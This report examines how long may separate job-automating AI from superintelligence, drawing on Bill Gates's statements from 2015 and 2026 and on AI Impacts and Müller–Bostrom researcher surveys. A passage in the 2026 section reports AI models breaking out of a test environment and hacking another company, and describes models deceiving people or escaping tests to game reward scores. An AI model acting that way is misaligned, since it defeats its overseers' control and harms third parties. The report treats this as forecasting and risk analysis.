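# The expected time between job-automating AI and superintelligence

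## What Gates claimed in 2015 and what he says now

Forecasters disagree about how much time will pass between artificial intelligence (AI) that can do people's jobs and AI that far surpasses people. Some expect a few years or less, others several decades. A long interval would let governments deal with unemployment first and superintelligence later. If the interval is short, they would face both problems at once. Forecasters also disagree about whether job-automating AI must come first, and whether AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses people.

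Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took a position on the time between job-automating AI and superintelligence in a few lines he wrote on 28 January 2015. He has said much more since, mostly in 2026, and his later statements are hard to reconcile with the early one.

### The answer on Reddit

During a public Q&A on Reddit in 2015, a user asked Gates how much machine superintelligence would threaten humanity's survival. Gates replied that he was in the camp that is concerned. He wrote that "first the machines will do a lot of jobs for us" without being superintelligent, and that this should be positive if people manage it well. "A few decades after that", the intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He added that he agreed with Elon Musk and some others, and did not understand why some people were not concerned (The Fiscal Times, 2015).

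Musk had recently pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research into AI's possible harms. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence would "redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate" and leave humans behind. Reporters grouped the three men together, but Hawking described a runaway process, while Gates allowed for decades of useful machines first.

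### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly all mental work, though some authors require it to surpass large organisations of humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work, though authors disagree on the exact threshold. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It comes from surveys in which the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when they expect it to arrive. Those tasks include plumbing and surgery, so HLMI needs good robots, while AGI may not. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the term can also mean the time this transition takes.

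Gates's gap covers more than a takeoff, because it starts when machines do many jobs, possibly long before they match people across the board:

gap = (time from "a lot of jobs" to human-level AI) + (takeoff)

Suppose machines do a lot of jobs by 2026, reach human level in 2046 and become superintelligent in 2048. The takeoff would last two years, but superintelligence would still arrive a few decades after job automation, as Gates predicted. A fast takeoff therefore counts against his prediction only if human-level AI also follows soon after the first wave of automation.

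The distinction between feasibility and adoption also matters throughout this report. Suppose a clerk matches invoices to purchase orders, enters them in the ledger and queries the ones that look wrong. Her job is feasible to automate once a program can do all of it as well as she does, for less money. She may still be doing it five years later because the firm's ledger software is old, the auditors want a named person to answer for mistakes, or nobody has got round to installing the program. Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, happens when the program actually does the work.

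Gates wrote that machines "will do" the jobs, which is about adoption, whereas superintelligence exists once somebody has built it, however few people use it. Slow adoption could therefore make his predicted order wrong, even if machines were able to do the jobs before they became superintelligent. This would happen if machines could do most office jobs in 2030 and became superintelligent in 2040, but did not do most of those jobs until 2045.

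### Three claims and how to test them

The Reddit answer contains three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order: machines do many jobs before any machine is superintelligent | Machines do a large share of paid work while the best people still beat them at much mental work | Superintelligence exists while people still do most jobs |
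| Gap: a few decades separate the two | Twenty years or more of widespread automation pass without superintelligence | Superintelligence arrives within a few years of widespread automation |
| Date of concern: the danger comes after the gap | Job-doing machines stay under control and add little to the risk of catastrophe | Machines well short of superintelligence cause grave harm, or slip out of their makers' control |

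In his claim about the order, Gates sets no threshold for "a lot of jobs", which could mean a tenth of all work or nearly all of it. The lower the threshold, the more likely he is to be right. A superintelligence in 2030 would refute his claim about the gap, but nobody could confirm that claim before the 2040s. Until then, people have to argue from forecasts, growth models and measurements of how quickly AI speeds up its own development.

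In the third claim, Gates was estimating when AI would become dangerous. He can hardly have meant that people should put off worrying for a few decades, because he was already concerned in 2015 and puzzled that others were not. Someone who quotes him to show that the control of AI can wait until mid-century has misunderstood him.

He also gave no date for the job phase, so the few decades have no fixed start. He came closest when answering another question in the same session, about the next thirty years of computing. Cosmos reported that he expected vision, speech understanding and translation to be very good within ten years, and robots to have mastered tasks such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient. He thought that once machines could see and move easily, people would use them very extensively. That puts the start of the job phase at about 2025. He wrote much the same in his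 January 2026 annual letter, quoted by Pringle (2026) in *Fortune*, saying that AI had begun to affect the job market and that he thought the impact would grow over the next five years.

If the count starts in 2025 and "a few decades" means two to four, Gates's concern would arise in 2045–2065. But "after that" could equally mean after machines have finished taking over the jobs. Gates now expects that whole transition to last about twenty years, until around 2046, which would move the range to 2066–2086. The phrase is too vague to forecast a particular year, but it does rule out superintelligence in the 2020s or 2030s if the job phase began no earlier than the mid-2020s.

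### The reply from 2015

Within days, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) objected that nothing indicated that superintelligence was a tangible threat, or even a serious research priority. Its writer had questioned several people who built AI systems, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the two founders of Vicarious, a start-up that Musk had invested in. The article reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence.

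He argued that intelligence does not bring autonomy, so a search engine can outdo any person at searching without acquiring aims of its own. He also argued that the problem of general, human-level intelligence will not suddenly solve itself. He wrote that the common theme in the researchers' replies was time, and that they did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise "now or in the future".

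Much of this criticism did not apply to Gates, who had predicted nothing sudden and had put the danger decades away, after a long period of useful automation. A researcher could have accepted that timetable and still thought the subject premature. The disagreement was over whether a danger decades away deserved attention in 2015. A handful of engineers, two of them from one company, are weak evidence of what the field believed about that, though the writer said he had chosen them for their research, not their opinions. The point about autonomy is more substantial, because it bears on whether a very capable machine has to be dangerous at all. It applied better to the search engines of 2015 than it does to today's AI agents, which people use to carry out long tasks autonomously.

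Gates's worries changed in the following years. In another Reddit session, which the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016) covered, he shared Musk and Hawking's fear of a few people controlling a platform with extreme intelligence. By July 2023 he was calmer, and Fortune (2023) reported him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. Earlier that year, in *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay reprinted by the human-resources association SHRM, he had listed sales, service, payables and accounting as work for which companies would soon train AI. He expected workers to keep these jobs and the AI to "empower people to do this work more efficiently".

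### Gates in 2026

In the summer of 2026 he changed his tone. Gates (2026) wrote in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay published on his website on 26 August, that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He told the *New York Times* that recent progress had far surpassed his expectations (Weise, *Big Tech downplaying grave AI risks for profit, warns Bill Gates*), which implies that his earlier timetable was too slow. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had shaken him. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he said that such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

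The essay mentions the accounting worker again, now as someone "who's replaced by a bot". *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged reprint, gives his reasons for thinking this transition differs from earlier ones. Americans' move from farms to offices took generations and created new jobs that needed human thinking, whereas AI can substitute for the thinking itself. He wrote that American unemployment reached roughly 25 percent in 1933 and fell as demand returned. AI may not push it that high, he said, but the losses will not go away with the business cycle. So far he saw only a modest effect on white-collar work, concentrated among the young. Robots were "not as far along as AI", and he expected them to start competing with people at some physical tasks by the end of the decade. That forecast is later and more modest than his 2015 forecast about fruit picking.

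He also described how companies would come to adopt AI that can do a job. For now, a person has to check an AI system's output. Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates's 5,784-Word Warning on AI* quotes his argument that once the work is free of errors, the system can run without anyone checking in, and companies "will have every economic incentive to let it". He expected law, customer service, software and manufacturing to be affected over the course of a decade. The argument is plausible for the invoice clerk. It is weaker where the law or customers' preference for dealing with a person stands in the way, and Gates would like more such obstacles. He proposes taxes on robots and AI usage, and a class of "Human Reserved" jobs that people would keep even where machines do them better. Such policies delay adoption but not progress in AI capability, so the better they work, the more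 likely superintelligence is to arrive while people still hold most of the jobs.

Gates looked furthest ahead on the podcast *Decoder* on 22 October. Business Today quoted his "big concern" as a "20-year transition period" with winners, losers and a lot of disruption before an age of abundance. He expected significant harm from cyberattacks and in the job market within two to three years, and thought robots might be able to build houses, grow food and perform surgery within about two decades. These figures are compatible with the decade in his essay because they refer to different stages. The first damage would come by about 2029, offices and factories would be transformed by the mid-2030s, and machines could do almost every kind of physical work by the mid-2040s. He acknowledged that all of this could come sooner or later than he thought.

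### What he has kept and what he has changed

Gates has only partly kept the order he gave in 2015, when he expected machines to do jobs before they became superintelligent. He says job losses are starting now, from systems that nobody would call superintelligent. But on *Decoder* he attributed most white-collar losses to superhuman AI: "As the AI achieves superhuman intelligence, the scarcity of white collar skills goes away."

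How far this departs from the 2015 claim depends on what Gates meant by "superhuman". If he meant superhuman ability at particular tasks, his original order still holds, with job automation coming before superintelligence. A program could be better than any accountant at accounting but very bad at running a laboratory. If he meant superhuman ability in general, superintelligence arrives while AI is still automating jobs, and before robots take over most physical work.

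The gap Gates described in 2015 between job-automating AI and superintelligence has held up less well. He still speaks of twenty years, and the end of his transition, around 2046, happens to fall at the early edge of the range his 2015 answer implies. But those twenty years now run from the first disruption to abundance, with superhuman machines appearing somewhere along the way. He also now expects the trouble during those two decades and the reward afterward, whereas in 2015 he expected the decades of automation to be pleasant and the danger to follow. This isn't a retraction, but his present account leaves little room for a few decades in which machines do people's jobs but are not yet superhuman.

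Gates has plainly changed his mind about when AI becomes a concern. He said on *Decoder* that AI is already "by far the most dangerous technology ever invented". Constantin (2026) reported in *The most dangerous thing* that he thought AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cyberattacks early in the year. Gates told Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that "other than robots, I'd say the bad stuff is imminent".

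But most of that bad stuff is misuse by criminals and terrorists with better tools. Beastcoin had asked about the machines themselves, and there Gates has changed his view less, still putting the largest danger about where he did in 2015. In his essay, harm that AI systems do of their own accord comes "eventually". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* relays a line from CNN that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control". La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bill Gates prévient que l'IA entraînera 20 ans de bouleversements* (2026) reports that he hopes humanity will keep control even in the age of abundance.

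Yet he no longer treats that danger as wholly in the future. He told Fried that the risks, control of AI among them, were "all like flashing either yellow or red", and he wrote that AI systems already sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*). According to *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese write-up of the *Decoder* interview, Gates traced such behaviour to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for high scores. If the designers forget to write a rule into the score, the model may break that rule to score higher, even by deceiving people or leaving its test environment. This does not require superintelligence, because a system can be skilled enough to find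 such a loophole long before it surpasses the best humans at nearly everything.

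## Researcher surveys on human-level AI and the automation of all jobs

Gates gave no year for the start or end of his gap. In May and June 2016, just over a year after his Reddit answer, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked AI researchers for dates, and AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times since. The answers bear on the first part of Gates's gap, from machines that do many jobs to human-level AI. They also contain a 56-year interval that resembles "a few decades" but measures something different.

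### Four rounds, 2016 to 2024

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round of the survey, with answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues, wrote to everyone whose address it could find, and paid $50 for a completed survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) analysed the 2022 and 2023 rounds together.

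AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures here come from press reports. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also gives a response rate of about a tenth.

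Each round asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at every task. Others gave dates for the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives once people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 and 2023, both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

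The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches even odds.

| Round | Invitations | Replies | HLMI | FAOL | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | random half of the authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| Dec 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

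AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059, and some accounts still give that year. The figure became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the latest survey. Respondents in 2016 expected HLMI in 45 years, and those in 2024 expected it in 18. If the forecast date had stayed the same since 2016, the 2024 figure would have been 37 years.

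The wider sample of 2023 does not explain the drop, because respondents from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. Forecasts for narrower tasks mostly moved in the opposite direction. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 such tasks with the 2016 round and found that later respondents gave earlier dates for only three and later dates for fifteen. Because the forecast for all tasks together moved earlier, respondents seem unlikely to have derived it from their forecasts for individual tasks.

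### How three answers become a headline year

No respondent ever drew a forecast curve. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. Those happen to be the median answers that one half of the 2023 respondents gave about HLMI. The team then fitted a curve from a standard family, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The density of a gamma distribution at t years from now is

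f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding up the density from zero to t gives F(t), the chance that the milestone arrives within t years. The fitting program looks for the k and θ that make the squared differences between F(t) and the respondent's own probabilities as small as possible.

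With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the curve gives 10 percent at 5 years, 50 percent at 20 and 88 percent at 50, close to the respondent's answer of 90. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points exactly, and some fits are much worse. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found a respondent who had put 90 percent on a milestone within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed.

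Combining the curves matters much more. Suppose the researcher above has two colleagues. One expects everything in half the time and answers 2.5, 10 and 25 years. The other expects it to take five times as long and answers 25, 100 and 250. Their fitted curves give these probabilities that HLMI has arrived:

| Years from the survey | Early colleague | First researcher | Late colleague | Mean | Median |
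|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 24% | 3% | 26% | 24% |
| 20 | 81% | 50% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 88% | 24% | 71% | 88% |

AI Impacts publishes the mean forecast. In this example, the mean reaches 50 percent after about 23 years and the median after 20. The gap is much larger at 80 percent, which the mean reaches after 83 years and the median after 39, because a single doubter can hold the mean down for a very long time. If the colleague with the latest forecast had answered "never", the mean could not have risen above 67 percent.

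Some respondents answered "never", and in 2023 the team recorded that as 100 million years. Nobody averages the years because these answers would dominate the result. For example, the average answer for when full automation of labor (FAOL) would become 90 percent likely is around a million years.

Adamczewski's figures show the same effects in the 2023 survey, along with the effect of pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

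| Method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His date for occupations, 2110, is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled forecast of 2073 is 26 years later than the HLMI forecast of 2047, but it also adds the occupation answers, takes the median and uses the flexible curves, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Most of it probably comes from the occupation answers, which are much later.

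Adamczewski found that people had reported the task date, 2047, far more widely than the occupation date. If the two questions are about the same event, quoting only 2047 cherry-picks the more exciting result, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled date of 2073 applies to neither. He had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was. His firmest advice was to show how much respondents disagree. In his pooled data, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1 percent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. In the occupation answers alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so almost no respondent holds a view close to an average of 50 percent.

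### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts puts its timing questions in two forms and gives each respondent only one of them. In the fixed-probabilities form, people name the year by which a milestone reaches a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance. In the fixed-years form, they give the probability that it arrives within 10, 20 or 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40, a slip in an early round that the team has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.)

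The fixed-years form has produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities form in all of the first three rounds, although a perfectly consistent forecaster would give answers from the same curve to both. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-years form put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while those given the fixed-probabilities form put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, and the 17-year gap between them is larger than the thirteen-year drop in the published date since 2022.

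The drop is nevertheless real. Each round used both forms, and even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later forecast expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form and found it very unlikely to be due to chance. The surveys are therefore better evidence of the direction in which opinion has moved than of any particular arrival year.

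The form of the question affects answers about occupations even more. When asked to name the year for a given probability, the median respondent put a 10 percent chance of FAOL 40 years away and a 50 percent chance 70 years away. When asked for the probability within a set number of years, the median respondent gave 0 percent within 10 years, 2 percent within 20 and 10 percent within 50, the longest period offered. The date at which such a respondent would reach 50 percent is therefore extrapolated from the tail of a fitted curve, far beyond the period the question covered, and the headline date for FAOL partly depends on that extrapolation.

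Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. Psychologists had noticed the effect before AI Impacts but had no clear advice, so the team gives the two forms equal weight.

### Why all jobs come after all tasks

In every round, respondents have put FAOL 56 to 104 years later than HLMI, although by the definitions it should arrive no later. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation. FAOL is also the weaker condition, because it only requires that such machines could be built. Portfolio reports that the team still does not know why respondents put FAOL later.

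*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different participants, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. In 2023 the analysis used 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 on full automation of labor (FAOL). The team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views beforehand, and something in the questions must have produced the difference in their answers.

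One candidate is an assumption that only the HLMI question contains, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who expect a war or a collapse would leave it out of their HLMI date and include it in their FAOL date. The 2023 figures allow a rough check. With science undisturbed, the mean forecast for HLMI reaches 80 percent in 2110, which is about when the forecast for FAOL reaches 50. If d is the chance that a disaster stops the automation of work for good, disruption alone would account for the difference when

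(1 − d) × 0.80 = 0.50, so d = 0.375

Respondents would have to think such a disaster nearly 40 percent likely. Some may, but that estimate seems too pessimistic for the group as a whole.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), a preprint of the 2023 results, suggested that people may picture physical labour when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks". Other answers in the same survey make this less likely. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common group was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), then healthcare, management and the arts. Few of these are manual trades. Respondents also expected machines to be able to wire a new house 17 years after the survey, two years before machines could research and write a good machine-learning paper.

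The preprint also suggested that respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Someone who imagines the last human surgeon or judge leaving work will think of unions, licences and old habits, and give a late date. This could explain a good part of the difference, but it fits less well with the respondents' choice of computing and science as the last jobs to be automated, since those professions adopt new software faster than most.

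The order of the questions may matter more. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents to the HLMI question did not do this first. It is easier to give an early date for "every task" in the abstract than after thinking about what specific jobs, such as a surgeon's, involve.

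In the 2016 answers, the gap between HLMI and job automation appears even for a single occupation, AI researcher. Respondents who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of their own profession in 124. Those who had studied in Asia said 30 and 109. AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI covers, so the gap cannot be due to some other occupation that takes longer to automate. People seem to think of a job as more than its tasks, especially when it is their own. An invoice clerk matches, enters and queries invoices, but her job also includes knowing which supplier always sends the wrong form and deciding whom to ring about it. Those are also tasks, strictly speaking, but someone who reads "every task" quickly may not count them.

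The most likely explanation is therefore a mixture of question order, a fuller picture of what a job involves, and some respondents taking the wording to imply adoption. A survey could separate these effects by asking some people the HLMI question after the questions about the four occupations, and asking others the FAOL question with the assumption about science added. Until somebody does this, there is no good reason to treat 2042 as the researchers' real view and 2098 as a mistake, especially since the group that gave the later date had thought longer about actual work.

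### Why 56 years is not Gates's gap

The survey's 56-year gap does not support Gates's prediction, because the two events come in the opposite order. Gates expected AI to automate jobs first and a more powerful kind of AI to follow decades later. In the survey's combined forecasts, machines beat people at every task in 2042, and the last occupation becomes automatable in 2098. Taken literally, these dates imply half a century in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people while some occupation remains that no machine could do, which the definitions rule out.

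The events also differ. Gates was talking about machines doing "a lot of jobs," while the survey asks only what would be feasible, and FAOL covers all jobs. His gap ends with superintelligence, whereas a machine could qualify as HLMI by being only slightly better and cheaper than people at everything.

The dates for single occupations come closer to what Gates had in mind. In 2016 the respondents expected machines to be able to drive a truck by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and work as a surgeon by 2053, with HLMI following in 2061. That puts about 34 years between truck driving and HLMI, not counting any further time to superintelligence. This suggests that Gates's estimate of a few decades was an ordinary opinion among AI researchers when he wrote.

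How well Gates's gap of "a few decades" fits researchers' opinion depends heavily on which of two nearly identical questions one trusts, the one about HLMI or the one about automating all occupations. In 2023, the median respondent to the fixed-years questions gave even odds that retail sales would be automatable by 2043 and even odds of HLMI by 2063, an interval of twenty years. If the job phase begins around 2025, as Gates's own remarks suggest, the 2024 HLMI date of 2042 shortens the interval to seventeen years. That is a little less than "a few decades", though the time from HLMI to superintelligence, which the survey asks about separately, would be added to it. Using the occupation date of 2098 instead of 2042 would lengthen the interval to 73 years, decades more than Gates's gap requires.

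### Other surveys

In a smaller 2017 survey, the computer scientist Toby Walsh put an almost identical HLMI question to a broader range of specialists. Grace and colleagues report that his median AI expert gave 2061 and his median roboticist 2065. They compared these dates with 2057 for their own respondents, a little earlier than their headline date, and concluded that the result held outside machine learning. Similar people surveyed at about the same time did give similar answers, but their agreement did not make the date reliable, because six years later AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047.

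*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 about when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks that people are paid for, rather than all of them. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years, or by about 2043, and 99 percent within 50 years, or by about 2068. This measure is closer to Gates's "a lot of jobs" than anything in the AI Impacts series, and the 25-year gap between the two forecasts shows how much the date can depend on whether a question covers most tasks or nearly all of them.

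### Who answered, and when

Nine in ten people invited to the latest round did not reply. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and those with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Citations had no significant effect on the HLMI date, but region did. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, which may make the published date slightly too late.

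The most important underrepresented group is probably the staff of the companies that build the strongest AI systems. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample gives them too little weight, because AI Impacts finds respondents through conference papers and journal articles, and these companies have been publishing fewer of them. These employees see new models months before anyone else, and including more of them would probably make the forecast earlier. But it might not be more accurate, because their salaries and shares depend on rapid progress.

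A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), raises the opposite concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Just 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the survey. But it also means that most of these dates come from people who had not thought much about the question, and the median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire. The respondents know AI well, but few have any training or track record in forecasting.

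The latest data were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and respondents had seen nothing released in 2025 or 2026. The HLMI date had moved earlier in every round since 2016, so a survey today might well produce an even earlier one. The only recent evidence is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 22 percent said that AGI already exists, another 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent within three to five, so the median answer was around 2030. The poll asked about a system that matches a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks, a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. Even so, 52 percent of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

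## Researcher surveys on the time from human level to superintelligence

Two teams have asked AI experts how long the second part of Gates's gap, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would last. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts has asked a similar question since 2016. Both teams asked for the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and within thirty years, but not for any period in between. A researcher who was sure the step would take three years and one who was sure it would take twenty-nine would therefore both have answered 0 percent for two years and 100 percent for thirty.

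### Four groups of experts, 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported 170 responses. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human", a much lower standard than AI Impacts' definition, which covers every task. Their interval runs from HLMI to machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

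They later thought they should have explained what they meant by "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could drive, sell, clean and keep accounts might meet the second standard long before the first.

They wrote to four groups. The first was people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom distrusted bold claims about the field. The second was people who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012, most of whom did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The third was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The table gives each group's median answers.

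| Group | Responses | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom say experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That describes the pooled answers, but the most-cited researchers thought superintelligence within thirty years was no more than 50% likely, which is close to Gates's "a few decades". The AGI group considered it nearly certain.

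The AGI group raises the pooled figure because it supplied 42 percent of the responses. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, made this objection about the dates for HLMI, pointing out that people who specialise in general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. The same reasoning applies to the time from HLMI to superintelligence. With the four groups weighted equally, their medians average about 9 percent for superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 64 percent within thirty.

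The most-cited authors are also an imperfect guide. Only 29 of them replied, and the invitation said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book on superintelligence, so anyone who thought the subject silly had little reason to reply. Respondents also disagreed widely. Across all four groups, the mean probability given for superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI was 62 percent, well below the median of 75, because a minority gave very low figures.

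### Turning two answers into a length of time

It is tempting to turn these percentages into a number of years, which takes an assumption about what happens between the two points. The simplest is that every year adds the same amount of probability. The pooled chance rises by 65 percentage points over 28 years, from 10 to 75 percent, and has to rise by 40 points to reach 50:

t = 2 + 28 × (40/65) ≈ 19 years

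Alternatively, every doubling of the time could add the same amount, which puts more of the probability in the early years. Thirty years is 15 times two years, so

t = 2 × 15^(40/65) ≈ 11 years

On this second assumption the chance is about 27 percent after four years, 43 percent after eight and 60 percent after sixteen.

No respondent gave either figure, so both only illustrate the survey's answers. The median respondent at two years may also be a different person from the median respondent at thirty. The survey results leave the length of the takeoff very uncertain, since the same answers are compatible with about one decade or about two. The choice of group matters even more. The AGI group's answers give 7 years on the doubling assumption and 15 on the other. The most-cited authors' median answer was a 50 percent chance within thirty years, which gives 30 years without either assumption.

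### What AI Impacts asked about the years after HLMI

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three questions about what follows high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes the questions' wording.

In one question, respondents estimate the probability that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" will exist within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The question is about superintelligence, though it does not use the word. In another question, they estimate the probability that machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten, within the same two periods.

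The last question presents an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents choose from five ranges to say how likely they think the argument is to be broadly correct.

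Grace and colleagues compared the median answers from three rounds.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
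| Intelligence explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each round. Their answers about superintelligence are close to Müller and Bostrom's when the latter's four groups are weighted equally, and they come from a much broader sample of working researchers. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance to a takeoff of two years or less and a slightly better than 50 percent chance to superintelligence within thirty years.

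Respondents' answers varied widely around the medians. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2016 the middle half of respondents put the probability of vastly better AI within two years at 1 to 25 percent, and that of much faster technological progress at 5 to 50 percent. Opinion on the intelligence explosion is even more scattered. In 2023, 23 percent of respondents called the argument quite unlikely, 24 percent unlikely, 24 percent about even, 20 percent likely and 9 percent quite likely. The median answer was "about even", but fewer than a quarter of respondents chose it.

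The superintelligence question probably gets higher answers because it explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A program that did an invoice clerk's work no better than the first HLMI, but at a thousandth of the cost, would count as vastly better at that job. If falling computing costs did the same for every other profession, the condition would be met without any machine becoming more intelligent. Respondents who noticed this should have given a higher probability than they would have for superintelligence as most authors define it. However, the question requires superiority in all professions, while Müller and Bostrom required it only in most, and this stricter requirement should lower the answers.

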